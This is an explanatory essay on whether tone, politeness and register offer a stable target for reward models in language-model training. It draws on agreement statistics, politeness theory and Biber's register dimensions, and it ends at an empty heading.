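# Is there a stable ground truth for tone and register that a reward can track?

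## What tone and register are, and what a reward would have to track

Tone and register are aspects of how something is said rather than what is said. Companies train chat assistants partly on tone and register. People or other AI models judge the assistant's replies, and training makes replies like the ones they rated highly more likely. A judgment about a sum or a date can be checked against the correct answer, but it is much less clear whether a judgment about politeness or warmth can be checked against anything comparable.

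Take a small case. A traveller asks an airline's assistant whether she can still correct the name on her ticket, and the assistant could answer in any of these ways:

- "Yes, until 24 hours before departure. $40."
- "Yes, you can, and don't worry, this happens all the time! You've got until 24 hours before departure, and it'll cost $40."
- "Name corrections are permitted up to 24 hours before departure. A fee of $40 applies."

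The replies all give the same facts, but their wording alone can't determine which should score highest, because that depends on the reader. Someone reading on a phone in the security queue might pick the curt one. A nervous first-time flyer might pick the warm one, though a frequent flyer could find "don't worry" condescending. A travel agent who has to paste the answer into a letter to a client probably wants the formal one.

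### Register, tone, style, formality

A register is the variety of language that goes with a kind of situation, such as a news report, a contract, or a chat between friends. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) explains that linguists who study large collections of text treat the features of a register as functional, meaning that they occur in a situation because they suit it. For example, the formal reply above leaves out who does the permitting, which suits a rulebook that has to apply to every passenger.

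Tone is the attitude toward the reader or the subject that people perceive in a text, such as warmth, irritation or deference. Two texts can share a register and differ in tone. "Please send the form by Friday" and "As I have already asked, please send the form by Friday" are both ordinary office email, but the second sounds annoyed. Readers can't hear a writer's voice or see their face, and the words alone can leave the tone unclear, so some people online add tags like "/j" for joking or "/gen" for genuine.

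"Style" is the least settled of these terms. In the linguistic tradition just mentioned, it means one person's language habits, which is why it helps in disputes over who wrote something. People who train language models use the word much more broadly, for everything about how something is said, including tone, register, formality, length, and format. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this broad sense with a blunt and a supportive answer to somebody panicking about a presentation. The broad sense is the useful one for rewards because a person comparing two replies reacts to all these qualities at once.

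Formality is the best-known dimension of register, and it comes in degrees. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) borrows a definition in which formal text relies less on words whose meaning depends on when, where and to whom they are said ("tomorrow", "here", "you"). The paper calls text between formal and informal "casual". It also finds fundamental problems with the formality labels in GYAFC, the standard dataset for rewriting sentences between informal and formal.

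There is no agreed number of steps on the scale. The linguist Martin Joos described five styles of spoken English in the 1960s, from "frozen" to "intimate", and an international standard for terminology lists eleven registers, one of which is "neutral". Even that one is doubtful. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured the formality of language models' answers in several contexts, using signs such as Latin-derived vocabulary and word length. Answers in the supposedly neutral context were about as formal as those for news and for school, and they contained an unusual number of hedges. So a model given no instructions about style still writes in a rather formal one.

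### From a judgment to a reward

Lambert describes a basic recipe with three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they show raters pairs of replies to the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score preferred replies above rejected ones. Finally the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise the scores. Lambert describes this preference stage as largely about style and other things that are hard to quantify, so contested judgments of style are a normal part of the process.

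The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves every probability unchanged, so only the gaps matter, and a score of 3.2 for the warm reply means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

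Fitting a reward to preference data also loses information about how raters differ. Suppose that out of 100 raters, 60 prefer the warm ticket reply to the curt one. The best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. The gap would be the same whether every rater picks the warm reply six times in ten or, in a case of diverging preferences, sixty raters always want warmth and forty always want brevity. Unless the prompt gives some clue about who is asking, training to raise the score favours the warm reply even for the forty who want brevity. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, because people make these judgments under instructions, time pressure and cultural context, and two reasonable raters may disagree.

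Developers can replace the human rater with an AI judge, a language model prompted to score or compare replies. The judge often works from a rubric, meaning a list of criteria with weights, and the reward is then a weighted sum, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) sets out:

reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w_K × s_K

where s is the judge's score on a criterion and w the weight of that criterion. If one criterion is "sounds empathetic" and another is "answers every part of the question", the weights decide how much empathy is worth in units of completeness. Somebody has to choose them. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) a language model writes five to ten criteria for each prompt, and its instructions list tone and empathy among the possible topics, alongside factual correctness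 and formatting. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes a step further for emotional-support conversations and trains the rubric writer itself. A rubric earns more when a judge using it scores the reply that people preferred above the one they did not. So the human preference has not gone away. It has moved down a level.

There is some evidence that training on rubric scores changes style most easily. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on rubric scores for 402 prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each. The mean score on 81 test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The criteria for style, phrasing and format gained most, while some of the factual ones stayed unmet. This is weak evidence, because the rise is small, the test set is small, and the paper used the same test prompts to choose the best version of the model.

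### Three things "ground truth" could mean

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) define ground truth as the true value of the concept a label is meant to capture. They call it nebulous because an item's true value may be unknown or contested, and there may not be just one. For style, "ground truth" can mean at least three different things, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

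One is *textual features*, the countable properties of a text, which don't depend on any reader's opinion. The warm ticket reply has three contractions and an exclamation mark, while the formal reply has no contractions and one passive verb. Linguists in the tradition of Douglas Biber count dozens of such features, and *Neurobiber* (2025) automates the counting.

*Perceived tone* is how members of a specified group of readers hear a text in a specified situation. The claim "the warm reply sounds friendly" is incomplete until it specifies the readers and the situation. The complete claim may well be a proportion. For example, most first-time flyers might hear the reply as friendly while only half of frequent flyers do. Both proportions would then be correct, and there would be no further fact about how friendly the reply really is.

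*Preferred tone* is how the members of a stated group want a text to sound in a stated situation. It often differs from perceived tone. Two travellers can both hear the curt reply as curt but disagree about whether they like it. A rater who answers the question "which reply is better?" expresses a preference, mixed with views about content. Such answers are easily mistaken for a measurement of how polite the replies were.

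A reward can target any of these. One based on features is easy to verify but just as easy to game, for example by scattering exclamation marks through the text. Rewards based on perception or preference are closer to what developers care about, but they require a specific group of people, a specific situation, and some reason to think the group's answers are stable.

### What stability would take

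A stable ground truth for tone and register involves three conditions. Different raters should reach the same verdict on the same text. Each rater should reach the same verdict again on another day, which is called test-retest reliability. The verdict should also stay the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, so a rater who picks reply A as "more polite" should pick reply B as "ruder".

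Feature counts meet all of this almost automatically once the counters share a definition. Perceived tone needs all of it within the group, or at least needs the proportion of raters giving each judgment to stay the same. Preferred tone requires each person to be consistent from day to day and from wording to wording, but raters need to agree with each other only when a developer wants one score to serve everybody. Forty people who always want brief replies have a stable preference even if other raters want long ones. Harvey and colleagues note that agreement is not necessarily meaningful for tasks that ask raters for their preferences.

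Yet researchers usually measure agreement between raters and skip self-agreement. An earlier survey that Harvey and colleagues cite found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported test-retest reliability. One researcher they interviewed said of checking over your own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

The same person can score the same chatbot reply very differently on different occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, and found 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person. In about one in five pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Two cases from that group are extreme. One rater scored an identical exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot returns the greeting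 and offers help, at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest the likely reason is that the answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what is on the rater's mind. If so, the rater's judgment of its tone changed while the text stayed the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested equivalent wordings using PluriHarms, in which people score how harmful a request to a chatbot is. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. The figure comes from only three pairs of requests and concerns harm. Applying it to style requires care, because rewording a text changes its style. A fair test has to keep the text fixed and vary only the question. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) uses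 a similar design with AI judges that score search results for relevance. It keeps the scoring rubric identical and varies the surrounding words across five levels, from rude to deferential. Paraphrases serve as a control, so the design can separate the effect of politeness from the effect of rewording in general.

Ratings could pass all of these checks and still measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each rater can be perfectly consistent, so retesting would not expose the difference. "Polite" and "appropriate" are at least as open to interpretation. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, warns that high agreement can also result from oversimplified guidelines. Raters told to mark every text that contains "please" as polite would agree almost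 perfectly without measuring politeness.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that some agreement comes for free. Two people who label texts by tossing coins agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups.

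The correction can have startling effects when nearly all the texts are alike. Suppose two raters label 100 assistant replies as polite or impolite:

| | B: polite | B: impolite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: polite** | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| **A: impolite** | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **Total** | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 78 + 2 = 80 replies, so P_o is 0.80. Each rater calls 88% of the replies polite. Two people labelling at random at that rate would both say "polite" on 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of replies and both say "impolite" on 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%, so P_e is about 0.789. Kappa is then only (0.80 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or roughly 0.05.

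The low kappa reflects a real lack of agreement about which replies are impolite. Rater A marked twelve replies as impolite and rater B confirmed two of them, where chance alone would have confirmed 1.4. Their 80% agreement comes almost entirely from the fact that impolite replies are rare. If they had agreed on 40 polite and 40 impolite replies, with the same 20 disagreements, kappa would have been 0.60.

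Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, which *Measuring agreement among several raters* attributes to observed and chance agreement both being high. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) report on two veterinary specialists who judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether the dogs were fit for breeding. The specialists agreed on 53 dogs, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the verdicts by hand but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappa is exactly zero whenever one rater uses a single label throughout, because observed and chance agreement are then equal. This occurred in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms.

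Modern assistants' replies are mostly polite, so we should expect the table of ratings to be lopsided. A low kappa may then mean that the raters are inconsistent, or that the sample had too few rude replies to tell. This is a good reason to report raw agreement alongside kappa, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does for AI judges, though reporting the full table is even better.

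Agreement can also be lower because one rater is stricter than the others. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give an example in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Four of them call between 30% and 45% of the recordings abnormal, and the fifth calls 60% abnormal. On average, a pair of obstetricians agrees on 73% of the recordings, which rises to 88% when the strictest one is excluded. We can't tell from these figures who is right, and for a judgment of rudeness there may be no later outcome to check it against.

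Krippendorff's alpha approaches the matter from the side of disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, alpha is about 0.06, almost the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and on a rating scale it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

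For numerical ratings, agreement can also be measured with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the texts. If the texts contribute a variance of 3 and the raters and random error contribute 1, the ICC is 3/4, or 0.75. If the same raters then score very similar texts, with a variance of only 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.25/1.25, or 0.20, even though their judgment is no worse. The ICC can be calculated for a single rater or for the average of a panel, and the panel figure is higher because individual quirks partly cancel out. By the standard formula, if a single rater has a reliability of 0.57, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.80.

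The choice of measure can therefore change the impression completely. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) one set of annotators graded items from 0 to 4 and picked winners in head-to-head contests. Alpha for a single grade was 0.571. The ICC for the panel average was 0.802. Pairs of annotators agreed on 72.1% of the picks, and Fleiss' kappa on those picks was 0.421. None of these is the "true" agreement, since they answer different questions. The panel figure means that a fresh panel of the same kind would land near the same averages. It does not mean that the members agree. An average over people who want warmth and people who want brevity is repeatable too, even if it describes a reply that neither camp would choose. (Disagreement also limits how well any predictor can match the ratings, a limit known as the noise ceiling.)

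Researchers often translate such numbers into words. The most common scale, which J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, calls a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". They offered no evidence for the cut-offs, and James notes that the labels are not universally accepted. The 0.18 for the dogs' eyes is "slight" on the Landis and Koch scale and "poor" on two others. The 0.571 in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* would count as "moderate", yet it falls below the level that Krippendorff himself treats as reliable. A single label also doesn't show how uncertain the number is. Kappa for the five obstetricians was 0.45, which is "moderate", but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 0.67, or from "fair" to "substantial".

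## What politeness depends on besides the words

Two raters who disagree about how polite a reply is may have different standards, or they may share the same standards but imagine different people in the conversation. The labels look the same either way, but telling the raters who is talking to whom would help only in the second case. Linguists have argued since the 1970s about how much politeness depends on the wording and how much on the relationship, and the answer affects what a politeness score can mean for a text without context.

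### Face, and the weight of a request

Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, set out the theory that most later work either uses or attacks. They drew it mainly from English, Tamil and the Mayan language Tzeltal, and meant its principles to hold in every society. Its central idea is "face", which they define in the chapter *The argument* as the public self-image that every competent adult wants to claim. Face includes the wish to be liked and approved of (positive face) and the wish to act without interference (negative face).

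Much ordinary talk puts someone's face at risk, and Brown and Levinson call such moves face-threatening acts. A request threatens the hearer's negative face because it presses them to do something. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face. Speakers risk their own face too, since an apology admits a fault and a thank-you admits a debt.

Somebody who wants a file from a colleague has five options under this theory, from the bluntest to the most cautious:

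1. Ask baldly: "Send me the file."
2. Add warmth, for the sake of positive face: "You're a lifesaver with these spreadsheets. Send me the file?"
3. Soften the imposition, for the sake of negative face: "Could you possibly send me the file?"
4. Hint, which leaves room to deny having asked: "I can't seem to find that file anywhere."
5. Say nothing and do without.

The riskier the act, the further down the list the speaker should go. Brown and Levinson treat the risk, or weight, as a sum:

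W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large the imposition is by the standards of their culture.

As an example, someone asks each of three people, "Could you possibly send me the file?" Each factor is scored from 0 to 5, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| Hearer | Distance | Hearer's power | Imposition | Weight |
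|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stranger at another company | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Subordinate | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose that people normally keep "Could you possibly" for requests that weigh about 6. The stranger then gets as much care as the request calls for and hears it as polite. The friend gets far too much. Someone who is used to "send me that file?" may wonder what has gone wrong between them, and the request comes across as cold. The subordinate's case is harder to call. A little extra care from a manager can pass for good manners, but if the file was due on Monday and the manager has already asked twice, the same seven words sound sarcastic. (Nothing in D, P or R records that the manager has already asked.)

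The size of the favour matters as well as the person being asked. If the friend would have to spend an evening putting the file together, R might be 5. The weight would then also be 5, and "Could you possibly" would no longer sound cold.

Adding the factors together also hides them, so the wording can reveal how risky the speaker thinks the request is, but not why. A weight of 6 could come from a trivial favour asked of a stranger or from a large one asked of a slightly senior friend. Brown and Levinson make this point in the chapter *Derivative hypotheses* and describe how speakers exploit it. Someone who says "Hey, Harry, how about lending me your new car!" talks as if the favour were small. Harry may go along with that, or he may take offence because he thinks the speaker is presuming on their friendship or ignoring his rank. A rater who sees only the sentence has much less information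 than Harry, who knows the speaker.

### Polite wording and polite effect

The formula concerns the wording a speaker will choose, and is less help in explaining how hearers interpret a mismatch. Leech and Larina's *Politeness* addresses this with Geoffrey Leech's distinction between absolute and relative politeness. People can rank sentences on the absolute scale without context. "Can you help me?" is more polite than "Help me", and "Could you possibly help me?" is more polite still, because each step gives the hearer more room to refuse. Relative politeness depends on what the group and the situation call for, so a speaker can be too polite. In their example, "Could I possibly interrupt?" may sound coldly sarcastic to relatives who are hogging the conversation.

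In the 1980s Leech listed six maxims of politeness: tact, generosity, approbation (praise for others), modesty, agreement and sympathy. Leech and Larina merge them into a single strategy of placing a high value on whatever concerns the other person and a low value on whatever concerns oneself. The maxims can conflict. Two friends arguing over who will pay for dinner give up agreement for the sake of generosity, and neither minds. People also break the maxims on purpose. "You are a fine friend indeed!" is polite only on the surface when said after a quarrel. Insults between card players can be a sign of how well they get on.

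The absolute scale depends largely on textual features such as modal verbs and hedges, so a reward built on it would rise with every added "possibly", even when a friend would hear the word as cold.

### The hearer's verdict

From about 2000, a group of linguists went further and denied that wording has any politeness of its own. In a 2001 book, Eelen reviewed the main theories and argued that a shared ideology had made them miss much of everyday life. Eelen wanted to bring back the hearer, among other things. Haugh (2024), in *(Im)politeness as object, (im)politeness as perspective*, recounts that Eelen distinguished the politeness a speaker aims at from the hearer's judgment that somebody has been polite or impolite. A rating is a hearer's judgment, so it differs from what Brown and Levinson's formula describes, which is the speaker's aim.

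Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, argue that no expression is inherently polite, using requests for a pen as examples. A husband and wife might use "Lend me your pen" and "Could you lend me your pen?" interchangeably and find neither more polite. "Oi! Pen!" looks rude on paper but may be good-humoured banter. A request that starts "I wonder whether you would be so very kind" is excessive in many settings.

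In Locher and Watts's account, most talk is neither polite nor impolite, just appropriate, and nobody notices it. People call talk polite when it goes beyond what the situation requires and they welcome the excess, and over-polite when they don't welcome it. Locher and Watts expect people to react to over-politeness much as they react to rudeness, though they say this still needs testing. If they are right, adding courtesy to a sentence makes it more welcome up to a point, then less. Raters using a scale from "very impolite" to "very polite" can't mark a sentence as too polite.

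They also think that many English speakers would call the elaborate pen request polite and still dislike it. Watts similarly notes in *Politeness* that some people find polite language hypocritical, distant or unfeeling. So even a tone that people perceive as polite may not be the one they prefer.

The most troublesome claim for a reward is that reactions may vary even when the social context stays the same, because telling raters who is talking to whom would then not be enough. Locher and Watts offer little support for this claim. They call it "quite conceivable", and their evidence is a close reading of five extracts from conversations among family and friends in which Locher or Watts took part. They chose not to ask the other participants for their impressions, because they thought the question would make people judge on a polite-to-impolite scale that they may not have used at the time.

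Every politeness rating, including the ones used in training, is open to the objection that a rater must judge a reply that most users would have read without thinking about manners. The objection has some merit, but it is hard to find out how much hearers differ without asking them. Haugh (2007), in *The discursive challenge to politeness research*, raises this problem among others, noting that critics find the discursive method unclear and see little room in it for experiments or statistics.

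Haugh also doubts that ordinary people define politeness as going beyond what is expected. In surveys and interviews from Britain, Australia and the United States, English speakers connected politeness with consideration, respect, friendliness and appropriate language. These answers overlap a good deal, which is encouraging if raters are supposed to measure the same thing. But friendliness and respect can conflict, as they may in the warm ticket reply.

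Locher and Watts describe politeness as a matter of "discursive struggle". They mostly mean that each person judges behaviour against norms picked up from earlier encounters, and that these norms differ. Sometimes people disagree openly. In *Relational work and impoliteness*, Locher and Watts (2008) discuss an internet exchange in which participants disagreed about whether someone's behaviour in a restaurant was impolite.

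Haugh's 2024 paper discusses a better example, from recordings of Australian housemates. One of them, Jak, tells another to make room on the couch, adds an obscene insult, and gets the same insult back. Such exchanges are so common in the house that Haugh hesitates to call them impolite. Later Jak phones a friend's home and asks for "Jason", using "would", "please" and "thank you". A housemate overhears him, laughs, and tells him to ask for "Bunger", the friend's nickname.

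The person who answered the phone presumably noticed nothing odd, so the same words sounded ordinary to one hearer and comically formal to another. That supports the discursive linguists. But the laugh also suggests that the housemates share a norm firm enough that breaking it is funny, so perceived tone could be quite stable within that house. Raters who label other people's chats are in much the same position as the housemate who laughed, because nobody is addressing them and they judge by the norms they brought with them.

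### Other languages

Critics have also accused Brown and Levinson of treating Western habits as universal, particularly in assuming that people chiefly want to protect their individual freedom. But Leech and Larina point out that Brown and Levinson held the principles to be largely universal while allowing that cultures apply them differently. The formula can account for some of this variation, since a favour that counts as large in one country may count as small in another. The problem is more serious if the ladder of strategies itself is wrong.

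On the ladder, a hint ranks as more cautious than "Could you" because it puts less open pressure on the hearer. In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987), Shoshana Blum-Kulka tested whether people also find hints more polite, by asking Hebrew speakers and English speakers to rate requests for indirectness and politeness. They rated hints the most indirect, but conventional questions like "Could you" the most polite. Her explanation was that a hint also burdens the hearer, who has to work out what the speaker wants.

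In Russian, according to Leech and Larina, "Help me, please" with the respectful form of the verb is polite even to a stranger. An English invitation that adds "please don't worry if you have other plans" may strike a Russian as insincere, because it seems to make refusal too easy. They also retell a story from the linguist Jenny Thomas about classrooms in Russia, where students often answered "would you like to read?" with "no, I wouldn't". The students thought the teacher was asking about their preferences and didn't mean to be rude.

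*Studying Politeness across Cultures using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (Li, Hickman and colleagues, 2020) compares 5,300 English posts from Twitter users in the United States with 5,300 Mandarin posts from Weibo, a similar Chinese platform. Two native speakers rated each post from −3 (most impolite) to +3 (most polite), and the researchers checked which kinds of words correlated with the ratings. Expressions of gratitude correlated with politeness in both languages, but almost three times as strongly in Mandarin. Informal language correlated with impoliteness more on Weibo than on Twitter. The word "you" correlated with impoliteness only on Weibo, possibly because Mandarin speakers often leave pronouns out and an explicit "you" can sound like an interrogation.

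A reward that gave the same points for the same features in both languages would therefore score politeness wrongly in at least one of them. However, the American and Chinese raters judged different posts, so some of the gap may come from what people write about on each platform.

Sharing a language did not guarantee agreement either. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.661 for the Mandarin posts and only 0.528 for the English ones, even though a researcher had gone over a list of politeness strategies with the raters beforehand. Four people rated each of 625 English posts, and the intraclass correlation for their average rating was 0.766, which corresponds to about 0.45 for a single rater by the standard formula. Part of the reason may be that a short public post often gives few clues about whom it addresses or how well the writer knows them.

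### What telling raters the situation could fix

The file request shows how much damage missing clues can do. Suppose that 90% of a group of raters would call "Could you possibly send me the file?" polite when the hearer is a stranger, 50% when it is a subordinate, and 20% when it is a close friend. Now give them the sentence alone. Each rater has to imagine a situation. If half of them imagine a stranger, 30% a friend and 20% a subordinate, the share who answer "polite" is

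0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.61

A second group has the same standards, but only 20% of its members think of a stranger, while 50% think of a friend and 30% of a subordinate. The share who answer "polite" falls to 0.43, which flips the majority label even though the two groups would agree about each of the three situations.

When the hearer is named, raters no longer have to guess who it is, but this increases agreement only in some cases. With the sentence alone, two raters picked at random from the first group give the same answer 52% of the time. This rises to 82% if they know the hearer is a stranger and 68% if they know it is a friend. For a subordinate it is 50%, no better than before, because the raters have different standards for how to address one. Brown and Levinson's theory gives some reason to hope that most real cases are like the stranger's, but if Locher and Watts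 are right, many will be like the subordinate's.

*Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness* (Soubki, Choi and Rambow, 2024) offers indirect evidence. Two of the researchers labelled 1,850 sentences from 200 discussions between Wikipedia editors. They gave each sentence one of eight "face acts", which threaten or support the positive or negative face of the speaker or the hearer, or marked it as having none. On 100 sentences that both labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.69. So people who know the theory well and follow the conversation can agree fairly well about whose face is at stake.

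The 0.69 does not measure agreement about politeness, though. The researchers stress that a face act does not settle how polite a sentence seems, and they give two questions as examples. One editor asks whether there is "any reason why this category is named differently to the others". Another, who has just been challenged, asks why anyone would request a second review three days after the first one failed. Both questions impose on the hearer in the same way, but the second sounds ruder.

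Soubki and colleagues trained a model on their labels, ran it on about 1.3 million sentences, and compared the results with politeness scores from an existing program. Politeness had a correlation of just 0.01 with whether a sentence imposed on the hearer. The highest correlation, 0.31, was with thanks and other acts that put the speaker in the hearer's debt. These figures are rough because programs produced both the labels and the politeness scores. Still, the near-zero figure for impositions fits Brown and Levinson's theory, in which politeness depends on how the speaker softens an act as well as on the act itself. According to Soubki and colleagues, no dataset yet labels softening strategies in the theory's full sense.

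Coders also agree partly because they follow the same conventions. An earlier dataset classified compliments as agreement with the hearer. Soubki and colleagues, following Brown and Levinson, count them as impositions, because someone who says "you have a lovely smile" assumes that the hearer wants compliments from them. Coders who learn the same rule will agree with each other about compliments but disagree with coders who learned the other rule.

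The study supports the idea that power affects politeness. Wikipedia's administrators can block other editors, and experienced administrators had an average politeness score of 0.34, against 0.40 for inexperienced editors without such powers. The formula predicts that administrators would score lower, since people need less caution with hearers who have less power over them. Context also mattered for the acts, as the model labelled a sentence best when it was also given the four sentences before it.

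Developers could give raters the distance, power and imposition along with the text, but they would have to define these terms. Spencer-Oatey (1996), in *Reconsidering power and distance*, argued that researchers themselves needed to think harder about these concepts and the terms for them. Two colleagues who have shared an office for ten years and can't stand each other are close in one sense and distant in another. Distance is also hard to define for a chat assistant, because some people treat it as a tool and others talk to it like a colleague or a friend. An instruction such as "imagine that you are a nervous first-time flyer writing to an airline" gives raters far more context than "rate this reply for politeness", but each rater still has to decide how distant a person is from a program.

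## How register is measured in texts

The linguist Michael Halliday described the situation around a text in terms of field, tenor and mode. Field is the subject matter and what is going on. Tenor is who takes part and how they relate to one another, which includes Brown and Levinson's distance and power. Mode is the channel, such as a phone call, a letter or a chat window. In the airline case, the field is ticket rules, the tenor is a company serving a customer, and the mode is typed chat.

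Halliday thought that someone who knows all three can predict the kind of language that will be used, and that people make such predictions all the time without noticing. If the airline moved the same rule from the chat window to its printed conditions of carriage, few readers would expect it to say "you've got until". Anyone can check that prediction by counting how often such phrases appear in printed conditions.

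### Biber's dimensions

Douglas Biber's 1988 study of spoken and written English turned the counting into a method called multidimensional analysis, which the University of Bamberg's teaching page *2.3 Dimensions of English* describes in detail. Biber drew on a collection of about 500 written texts in 15 genres, another of 87 spoken texts, and some letters. A program counts 67 features in each text, mostly grammatical ones such as contractions, past-tense verbs and passives that don't name the doer, and converts the counts to rates so that texts of different lengths can be compared.

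The next step is factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding features whose rates rise and fall together. Texts with many contractions also tend to have more uses of "you", more "private" verbs like "think" and "feel", fewer nouns and shorter words. These features and about twenty others form one group. Each feature has a loading between −1 and 1 that measures how closely it goes with the group. Private verbs have a loading of 0.96, contractions 0.90 and nouns −0.80. Biber found seven such groups, though the last is weak and later studies mostly use six.

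Somebody then has to interpret the groups, because the numbers don't show why contractions and "you" occur together. Biber reasoned that they suit people who are interacting and expressing feelings, often in real time, while nouns and long words suit writers with time to pack in information. He therefore named this dimension "involved versus informational production", though another linguist might have chosen a different name based on the same numbers.

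Finally each text gets a score. In the simplest version, the analyst expresses every rate as a number of standard deviations above or below average, adds up the features with positive loadings, and subtracts those with negative ones. Take an email in which contractions are 2 standard deviations above average, "you" is 1 above, and nouns are 1.5 below. Those three features alone give it 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.5 points toward the involved end. The average over many texts gives a register its place on the dimension. These are approximate averages for two of Biber's dimensions:

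| Register | Dimension 1: involved (+) or informational (−) | Dimension 3: explicit (+) or situation-dependent (−) |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face conversation | 35 | −4 |
| Personal letters | 20 | −4 |
| General fiction | −1 | −3 |
| Broadcasts | −4 | −9 |
| Academic prose | −15 | 4 |
| Official documents | −18 | 7 |

Broadcasts are near the middle of one dimension and at the far end of the other. A single scale from informal to formal couldn't show this difference.

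Two fragments quoted by the University of Bamberg illustrate Dimension 3. One comes from an official document:

> "347 candidates were examined by the Surgical Section, 321 of whom were approved"

The other comes from a live football commentary:

> "the ball into touch - just below us here – a throw to be taken"

In the document, "321 of whom" refers to candidates already mentioned in the sentence, so readers can tell who is meant. The commentary uses "below us" and "here", which mean little to anyone who doesn't know where the commentator is sitting. Relative clauses like the one in the document raise a text's score on this dimension and adverbs of time and place lower it, though neither fragment is better English.

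### Why counts are the most stable candidate

Feature counts are closer to a stable ground truth than anything else in this field, because a program gives the same text the same counts every time. A different program may give slightly different counts, which is inconvenient but isn't a disagreement about style. Because of such differences, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, relabelled a collection of conversations that already had grammatical labels.

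There is also some evidence that registers are stable over time. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compared opening paragraphs of New York Times articles from the winter of 2023–24 with others from the spring of 2025, and found that the variety of grammatical constructions and word types had hardly changed. Eighteen months is a short time, and variety is only one property of a register, but a developer could use a target that changes this slowly.

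A register is a distribution of scores. News reports differ from one another, and even a single text is uneven. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, split British texts of many genres into two parts and found that the second parts scored 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1, on average, than the first. News reports therefore have a typical range of scores rather than a single correct score, and a report is no worse for being some distance from the middle of that range.

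Nieth and colleagues compare spreads with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from the similarity of two texts, which is 1 if their feature rates are identical and falls toward 0 as the rates diverge. Then

MMD² = (average similarity among human texts) + (average similarity among model texts) − 2 × (average similarity between human and model texts)

Suppose that in some register half the human texts have no contractions and the other half have 20 per thousand words. A model that always writes 10 per thousand matches the human average, though none of the human texts has that rate. Let the similarity be 0.5 for texts that are 10 apart and 0.06 for texts that are 20 apart. The average similarity is 0.53 among the human texts, 1 among the model's texts, and 0.5 between the two sets, so MMD² is 0.53 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.53. If the model wrote no contractions in half its texts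 and 20 per thousand words in the other half, MMD² would be 0.

Two samples of human text never match perfectly, so Nieth and colleagues drew many pairs of human samples, with 600 texts in each, and measured the distance between them. The upper limit was about 0.0025 in every register they studied, and they treat anything well above that as a real departure from human writing. A reward based on this distance would be harder to game than one that increases with each exclamation mark, because a model that overused exclamation marks would increase its distance from the human texts.

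### Choosing the target

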